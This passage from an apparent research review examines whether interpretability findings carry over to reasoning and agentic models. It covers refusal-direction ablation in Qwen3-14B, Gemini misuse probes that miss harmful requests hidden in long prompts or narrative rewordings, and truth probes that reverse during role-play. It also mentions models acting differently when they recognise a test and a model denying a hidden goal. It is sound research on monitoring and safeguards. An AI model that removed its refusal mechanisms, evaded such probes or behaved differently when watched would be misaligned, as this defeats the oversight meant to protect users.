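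Scores from 2 to 5 include cases where the model recognises a test but nothing connects this to its actions, so recognition may be more common than the shares suggest. The scores also don't show the direction of the effect. A model that refuses to delete files because it suspects a test and a model that deletes them because it thinks nothing is real could both score 8. As cheema points out, the Mythos 5.2 card contains little or no estimate of how far, or in which direction, recognition changed behaviour. Suppression experiments are designed to provide that estimate, so transcript ratings cannot replace them.

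The ratings also depend on a judge that outsiders cannot test against the activations. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside review of an earlier assessment, objects that the evaluators come largely from the same model family as the model under study. So their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Giving the judge readouts from random features, and counting how often it still finds a connection, would be a useful check.

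Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 also reports behaviour that resembles the gap between chat and tool use in open models. The model's results on the standard safeguards tests were broadly comparable to those of Opus 5. But when it worked as an agent in coding and computer-use settings, without the extra safeguards used in production, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. The two sets of tests use different requests, so this is not a matched comparison like the one Gupta and colleagues made. Testing whether a weaker refusal signal is responsible would require access to the model's activations.

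### Probes for long inputs to Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied how to use probes to flag harmful requests in a product that receives very long prompts. They trained classifiers on activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The classifiers used only activations from the input, not from the model's reasoning or tool calls.

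The simplest design is a linear probe of the kind used on chat models. It scores each token and averages the scores:

score = (1/n) Σ w·xⱼ

Here n is the number of tokens, xⱼ is the activation at token j and w is the probe's direction. Averaging works badly when the harmful part is short relative to the prompt. Suppose 50 harmful tokens score 4 each and every other token scores −1. With 50 other tokens, the average is 1.5 and the probe flags the prompt. With 900,000 other tokens, the average is almost exactly −1 and the probe misses the harmful request.

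An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others, but hundreds of thousands of small weights can still outweigh a few large ones. Other designs, including the deception probes that Zhang and colleagues applied to agent transcripts, use the highest score on any token. These become more likely to raise false alarms as prompts get longer. If one harmless token in a million scores high by accident, the chance of a false alarm is 0.1% for a prompt of 1,000 tokens and 59% for a prompt of 900,000. Kramár and colleagues selected a compromise that takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest average, so one stray token has less influence.

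The table compares these designs with Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to classify the requests. Long attacks hide a harmful request in a large amount of code. Ordinary long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | False alarms, ordinary long prompts | False alarms, harmless multi-turn security talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
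| Linear, average of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% | 8.2% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 13.6% | 75.4% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Attention, highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% | 11.5% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% | 19.7% |

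The first two rows are the most informative about transfer. Both probes are linear and learn their direction from the average over short prompts. The second differs only in use, when it keeps a running average that favours recent tokens and reports the highest value. This change reduced the share of long attacks missed from 99.1% to 1.7%. So the direction could still pick out the harmful tokens in a long prompt, but the first probe's averaging had hidden them. A researcher who saw only the first row might have concluded that the direction does not exist in long prompts.

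The downside was many false alarms, including on three-quarters of the harmless conversations about security. The percentages are consistent with a test set of only 61 conversations, so smaller differences in the last column mean little, but this one is far too large to be noise. The probe probably responds to the subject of hacking as well as to harmful intent, just as a refusal probe can respond to a harmful topic.

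Training the attention probe on long prompts also solved the length problem, but made training 22 times as expensive. The ten-token window did nearly as well without long training data. AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, generated about 2,500 candidates and found another design that did nearly as well without long training data. That design missed 4.8% of long attacks and raised false alarms on 1.7% of ordinary long prompts. Choosing a better design helped far more than choosing the best of 100 random starting points for the same design.

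The selected probe still missed 26.3% of conversations that turn malicious over several turns, even though its training data included examples of them, which it did not for long prompts. Each message in such a conversation may look harmless, and there may be no ten-token window that stands out, which could explain why a design that handles long prompts still struggles here. The training examples were also synthetic. Narrative rewordings of harmful requests were harder still. The selected probe missed 42.5% of them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.7%.

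Kramár and colleagues also combine the errors into one overall figure, which puts most weight on false alarms in ordinary traffic. Their formula weights missed attacks 2.5 times as heavily as false alarms on harmless security questions, but the published totals match equal weights for the two. In those totals, Gemini 2.5 Flash has an error of 2.04% and the selected probe 2.64%. With the formula's weights, these become about 3.1% and 4.2%, while the plain attention probe's error rises from 3.53% to about 7.3%. The new designs do better than the older ones in both calculations, but neither calculation supports the paper's claim that one of the new designs outperforms every language model tested.

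The main argument for probes is their low running cost. The selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model classifier, because it uses activations that the monitored model has already computed. It can also classify the clear cases itself and send uncertain ones to a language model. When it sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combined system had a lower error than either alone, although the uncertainty ranges were wide.

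Google DeepMind has used these findings to deploy misuse probes in public versions of Gemini. Outsiders cannot inspect the training prompts or activations, and the published error rates come from prepared test sets, so these rates do not measure how many attacks the deployed probes miss. The probe designs are easier to check because Kramár and colleagues also compared them on public datasets, where ordinary attention probes performed very well as long as the training and test prompts came from the same source.

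## Why re-tests disagree

Two studies of refusal in Qwen3-14B got opposite results. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) chose a direction by sweeping over layers and token positions. Ablating it raised compliance with harmful requests from 11% to 91%, and adding it cut compliance with harmless requests from 94% to 1%. When Gupta and colleagues ablated a direction in the same model, its refusal rate on harmful requests rose from 78% to 94%.

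The sweep selected layer 25 of 40. Gupta and colleagues used layer 33 because the average activations for harmful and benign requests were furthest apart there. But every layer adds to the residual stream, so activations tend to grow with depth. The gap between the averages can grow too, even if it has no more influence on the reply, so choosing the layer with the largest gap favours late layers. The layer-33 direction also failed the KL check, with a divergence of 1.59 on ordinary harmless requests against a limit of 0.1. If a model were certain of its first word, a divergence of 0.1 would reduce that word's probability to 90%, and 1.59 would reduce it to 20%. Four of the 21 candidate layers passed the check.

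The failure at layer 33 therefore can't refute the result at layer 25. The sweep showed that the model has a direction that controls refusal, and this can be true even if another vector doesn't control it. Arditi and colleagues' procedure would also have rejected that vector.

The layer-33 vector has some connection with refusal. Adding it at its natural size made the model refuse 33% of benign requests. Adding it at 1.5 times that size raised this to 53%, but 18% of the outputs were broken. It is less clear why ablating the vector raised refusal. Ablating a random direction left the refusal rate at 78%, but in a space of several thousand dimensions, a typical activation has almost no component along a random direction, so removing it changes little. A better control would be to ablate a direction that is unrelated to refusal but accounts for as much of the activation as the layer-33 vector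 does.

The two studies also differ in whether the model was reasoning. Gupta and colleagues switched thinking off. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* describes its direction as governing refusal while the model generates its chain of thought, which implies that thinking was on. This difference may affect what controls refusal more than how often the model refuses. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) compared four models, including Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, with reasoning on and off, and found that the rate of non-compliance changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. The wording of refusals changed more, with bare refusals falling from 18.3% to 8.9% in Qwen3-32B and refusals that gave ethical reasons becoming more common.

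### Three possible explanations

When a finding from chat models seems to fail in a new study, the cause may be the method, the model or the setting, and each explanation leads to different predictions.

1. **The method failed.** The model has a usable direction, but the researchers chose the wrong layer, used an unsuitable contrast to compute it, or judged the replies in a way that hid the effect. In that case, a different layer, contrast or judge should produce the expected result in the same model and setting.
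2. **The model differs.** Distillation or safety training has changed how the model represents or uses the property. A thorough search should then fail in this model and succeed in a close relative, with the same prompts and judge.
3. **The setting differs.** A long context, a set of tools or an assigned role changes what the direction does. The same vector should then work in one setting and fail in another without any change to the model.

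Both groups used Qwen3-14B, so a difference between models can't explain their conflicting results. To test whether the choice of layer or the thinking setting explains them, researchers could try both directions on both sets of prompts, with thinking on and off and the same judge throughout. If the layer-25 direction lowered refusal on Gupta and colleagues' prompts with thinking off, the choice of layer would be the likely cause. If it worked only with thinking on, the thinking setting would matter.

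### Layers, prompts and judges

Other evidence already points to the choice of layer as a cause of the disagreement. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reports full sweeps over layers and tokens in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Ablating the selected direction removed refusal and preserved the models' abilities, while ablating other candidates harmed their abilities and left some refusal. Gupta and colleagues saw both problems in Qwen3-14B.

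Joad and colleagues, who used a fixed layer and token, still saw many refusals in Llama 3.1 8B after ablation. Since the sweep found a direction that removes refusal in that model, their fixed choice is now a more likely explanation than redundant routes to refusal.

The contrast used to compute the direction probably matters less for Qwen3-14B. Gupta and colleagues computed a second vector by contrasting harmful requests that the model refused with harmful requests that it answered. Its cosine similarity with the original vector was 0.86. This check also used layer 33, so it can't show whether the two contrasts would give similar vectors at a better layer.

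The test prompts may have made refusal harder to remove. One is a request to pull a student's full academic history and email it to the user. A model without tools can't do this, so it might reply that it has no access to student records even if it no longer objected on safety grounds. Whether that counts as a refusal depends on the judge. Such replies could explain why refusal stayed high, but not why it rose. Sorting the replies by stated reason would show how many cite inability and how many cite harm.

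Judges can also disagree about replies that avoid the request without declining it. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) split the refusal direction in Gemma 2 9B into components and ablated one at layer 31. Before ablation, a judge model classified every reply to the harmful prompts as a formal refusal. Afterwards, it classified 75% as refusals, 15% as deflections and 10% as neither. The refusal rate therefore falls from 100% to 90% if deflections count as refusals, and to 75% if they don't.

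### Steering is unreliable in chat models too

A re-test can also fail because the vector was never reliable. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested difference-in-means vectors on 40 multiple-choice datasets in two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. They added each vector at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured how far the model favoured the answer that shows the trait:

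propensity = score of the trait answer − score of the other answer

Steerability is the slope of the propensity against the steering strength. If the propensity is 1, 2 and 3 at strengths −1, 0 and 1, the steerability is 1. If the propensity is 3, 2 and 1 at the same strengths, the steerability is −1, and the vector pushes the model in the wrong direction.

In several datasets, the vector pushed the model the wrong way on almost half of the questions. An average can hide this. For example, if steering raises the propensity by 2 on 60 of 100 questions and lowers it by 1 on the rest, the average change is 0.8, which looks like a success. Another study with a different mix of questions could find no effect or the opposite effect.

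Some of the variation came from the answer labels. Tan and colleagues had randomised whether the trait answer was A or B, or Yes or No, so the vectors should have worked equally well with either label. In many datasets they still worked better with one label than the other, and which label worked better differed between datasets.

The researchers then added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the trait and steered with vectors from the original prompts. Datasets that had been easy to steer generally remained so (rank correlation 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen), but steering worked less well on average. It tended to transfer better when the model behaved similarly under both prompts, although this relationship was weak. That is inconvenient for safety work, which usually aims to move a model away from what it would otherwise do. The studies of tool calls found that adding tools also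 changes behaviour a great deal.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) looked for ways to predict which vectors would be reliable, using Llama 2 7B and 36 datasets. One useful predictor was the cosine similarity between each training pair's difference and the average difference. Steering was more reliable when this similarity was high. For example, the differences (5, 1) and (5, −1) average to (5, 0), and each has a similarity of 0.98 with that average. The differences (1, 5) and (1, −5) average to (1, 0), but each has a similarity of only 0.20, so the average describes neither of them well.

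Steering was also more reliable when the two classes were far apart along the vector relative to their spread. Gupta and colleagues chose their layer by the raw gap between the averages, which ignores the spread. But good separation does not guarantee reliable steering, as the refusal direction in GPT-OSS-120B showed.

All of these tests used multiple-choice answers, where one token determines the result, so they don't show how often refusal vectors push free-text replies in the wrong direction. A re-test can check this by reporting the effect on each prompt and running the same prompts through a chat model.

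### Different vectors with the same effect

Two studies can also find vectors that point in different directions and still steer a model alike. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that this is unavoidable. For a small steering step, the model's output scores are approximately

output = original output + αJv

where v is the steering vector, α is its strength and J describes how each output score responds to a small change in the activations. If Jv₀ = 0, the output ignores v₀, so steering with v + v₀ has the same effect as steering with v. Suppose the output depends only on the first of two numbers. Adding (2, 0) or (2, 5) then gives the same result, although the cosine similarity between them is only 0.37. Researchers who see only the output cannot tell which vector the model normally uses. This is what non-identifiable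 means.

The argument requires directions that don't affect the output, and the paper's evidence for these is weak. Venkatesh and Kurapath counted the dimensions along which activations varied across 200 prompts and found about 60 in Llama 3.1 8B. But changing activations along a direction in which they rarely vary could still affect the output. Two hundred prompts also cannot reveal more than 199 dimensions of variation, even if the model uses more.

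Their steering test compared each trait vector with the same vector plus a random one at right angles to it. They tested five traits in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B and used classifiers to score the outputs. The gap between the two versions, measured by Cohen's d (the difference in average scores divided by their spread), averaged 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. Effects below 0.2 are usually considered negligible. But the altered vector still contains the whole original, so similar trait scores are not surprising. In another test, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, which the researchers attribute to noisy classifiers.

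In Qwen, adding the random part moved the model's next-token scores 85–105% as far as steering itself had, so the random part did change the output.

In Qwen, adding a random part moved the scores only 0.67 to 0.73 times as far as replacing the trait vector with a random one. Replacement both removes the old vector and adds a new one. If these two changes are independent and equal in size, together they move the scores √2 times as far as one alone, so the expected ratio is 1/√2, or about 0.71. The result can therefore be explained without assuming that any directions are ignored.

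A third test compared two methods of computing each trait vector, a difference in means and a principal component. The cosine similarity between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet their effects differed little. This could mean that many directions can steer a trait, or that neither vector had much effect at the strength used. Comparing the steered outputs with unsteered ones would test the second explanation.

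There is better support for the narrower conclusion that different directions can steer the same behavior. Braun found that seven kinds of training prompt gave vectors that pointed in different directions but performed similarly. Joad and colleagues found much the same for refusal, and Wollschläger and colleagues found working refusal vectors at right angles to each other. A low cosine similarity between the vectors in two studies is therefore weak evidence that the models handle refusal differently.

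Ablation is a stricter test than addition, because a vector that is mostly made up of something irrelevant can steer a model well when added but do little when removed. The layer-33 vector in Qwen3-14B may be an example, because adding it induced some refusal but ablating it did not remove any refusal.

### Models that share a base but not their training

It is hard to isolate why results differ between models because researchers usually compare models that differ in many ways. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) computed one direction for refusals due to missing knowledge and another for refusals due to safety. Adding either direction raised refusal most in Llama, moderately in Qwen and least in Gemma. Safety training might explain this ranking, but so might scale, since the gap between harmful and benign requests was far larger in Gemma than in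 the other models that Gupta and colleagues tested.

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the Llama distilled from DeepSeek-R1 can be compared more closely, because both started from the same base model. In the Instruct model, a sweep across layers found a direction that removes refusal when ablated. Yamaguchi and colleagues also searched across layers in the distilled model, but ablating the best end-of-prompt direction worked far less well than ablating one from the chain of thought. This is some of the better evidence that training changed where the useful direction is found.

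Even here the setting changes along with the model, because the distilled Llama reasons before it answers and the Instruct model doesn't. The studies also scored refusal differently. Researchers can change the setting and keep the weights fixed by using models such as Qwen3-14B, which can answer with or without reasoning.

### Directions that change meaning during a conversation

The clearest case of a setting changing a direction concerns truth. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe to recognise factual answers in Gemma 3 27B. The model read a yes-or-no question with each answer filled in, and the probe scored the activation at the answer. The researchers then added up, over all questions,

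margin = score of the correct answer − score of the wrong answer

A correct answer that scores 2 and a wrong one that scores −1 contribute their difference, 3. If a conversation changes these scores to −1 and 1, the contribution becomes −2, and the probe ranks the wrong answer as more factual.

Telling the model that it was "opposite day" and showing it two reversed answers was enough to make the margin negative. The probe might have been detecting the answer that the prompt called for, so the researchers trained a new probe that also had to work on opposite day. They tested it on two scripted conversations, one about whether the model is conscious and one in which the model made claims about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god.

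The margin stayed positive for general science questions throughout both conversations but became negative for questions about the topic under discussion. The model's accuracy on the chakra questions also fell from 77.8% to 0%, while its accuracy on general questions remained at 95%. The probe thus seems to follow what counts as true in the role the model is playing. A lie detector based on it could pass a false statement because the statement fits the role.

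Conversation length alone does not explain the reversal, since the opposite-day prompt had only three exchanges. In a script where two copies of the model argued about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth as the copies took turns speaking. It changed far less after the model wrote a science-fiction story. Adding an exchange in which the model criticised its claims about chakras moved the margin part of the way back.

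These results fit the view, described in *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), that training and system prompts shape a persona and the model predicts how that persona would behave. They may also help explain why Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe flagged one model when it denied having a hidden goal while talking to enterprise customers, but almost never when it did so with free-tier users.

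Lampinen and colleagues also steered Gemma, using a direction computed just before the answer. Adding it made the model more likely to say yes to the chakra questions when there was no conversation, but more likely to say no after the chakra conversation. On the consciousness questions, the effect was similar with and without the conversation. Two researchers could therefore add the same vector to the same model and correctly report opposite effects on the chakra questions if only one of them included the conversation.

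The evidence covers only a few conversations and no tools. The researchers read most of the activations after the answer was already in place, so the readings don't show that the direction caused the answer. In Qwen3-14B, they reproduced the opposite-day reversal but could not test the longer conversations properly. Even without a conversation, that model got only 52.2% of the consciousness questions right, which is about chance.

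Answer format can also affect the results of refusal tests. Epifantsev and colleagues ablated the refusal direction in Llama 3.1 8B and tested the same hazardous questions in two formats. Ablation made refusal less likely on open questions that the model usually refused. On the multiple-choice versions, it hardly changed the probability of the correct letter, because there was little refusal to remove. Someone who tested only multiple-choice questions might have concluded that the direction has no effect.

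Holding the written reasoning fixed can also weaken an intervention. Yang and colleagues found that a model's original chain of thought partly counteracted steering. But researchers have to check how they use the direction before they attribute a disagreement to the setting. For example, Google DeepMind's linear probe for Gemini failed on long prompts only because of how it combined its token scores.

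### Will findings carry over to new models?

Chris Olah and colleagues argued in 2020 that similar features form in different neural networks, a claim known as universality. If they are right, a direction found in one model should usually have a counterpart in another. Tan and colleagues found some support for this. Datasets that were easy to steer in Llama 2 were mostly easy to steer in Qwen 1.5, with a rank correlation of 0.77, or 0.59 when the prompts changed. Tan and colleagues suggest that different models may arrive at similar concepts, citing Huh and colleagues and Gurnee and colleagues.

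But any model would be hard to steer on a badly written set of questions, and that could produce the same correlation. The correlation also compares how well the vectors worked, not whether they represent the same thing.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi are more doubtful, writing that findings from models without reasoning "do not straightforwardly carry over" because a reasoning model can decide to refuse at many points. Arditi also led the original study of the refusal direction. Lampinen and colleagues also urge caution about using a direction outside the setting where researchers found it.

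The Qwen3-14B results do not fit the doubts about reasoning models very well. The direction from the sweep worked while the model was apparently reasoning. The ablation failed with thinking switched off, when the model was most like an ordinary chat model, so a chain of thought did not cause that failure. Even where the direction worked, we can't tell from the high rates of compliance and refusal whether the model could still reason well, and Yamaguchi and colleagues found their most consistent damage in reasoning ability.

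Ablation increased harmful compliance in all four reasoning models, though less reliably than in chat models. Each reasoning model therefore had some direction that affected refusal, and the feature may persist even if ablation controls it less well. Similarly, the failure to extract an "evil" vector from GPT-OSS-20B showed a limit of the method and did not show that the model lacked the concept.

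Universality would be harder to defend if careful searches found no working direction in a new model and probes couldn't detect the property either. Skeptics would have to concede some of their case if the original procedure worked as well in several reasoning models as it did in chat models, without harming their reasoning.

The changes that Lampinen and colleagues observed complicate both positions, because a direction can reverse within one conversation even if every model has it at the start. In their tests the reversal was strongest in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, weaker in the 12-billion version and almost absent in the 4-billion one. Three sizes from one family can't establish a trend, and the smallest model may have shown little reversal because it follows long conversations less well. If the pattern holds, though, a direction computed from short prompts would become less reliable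 as models grow, even if larger models represent the world in more similar ways.
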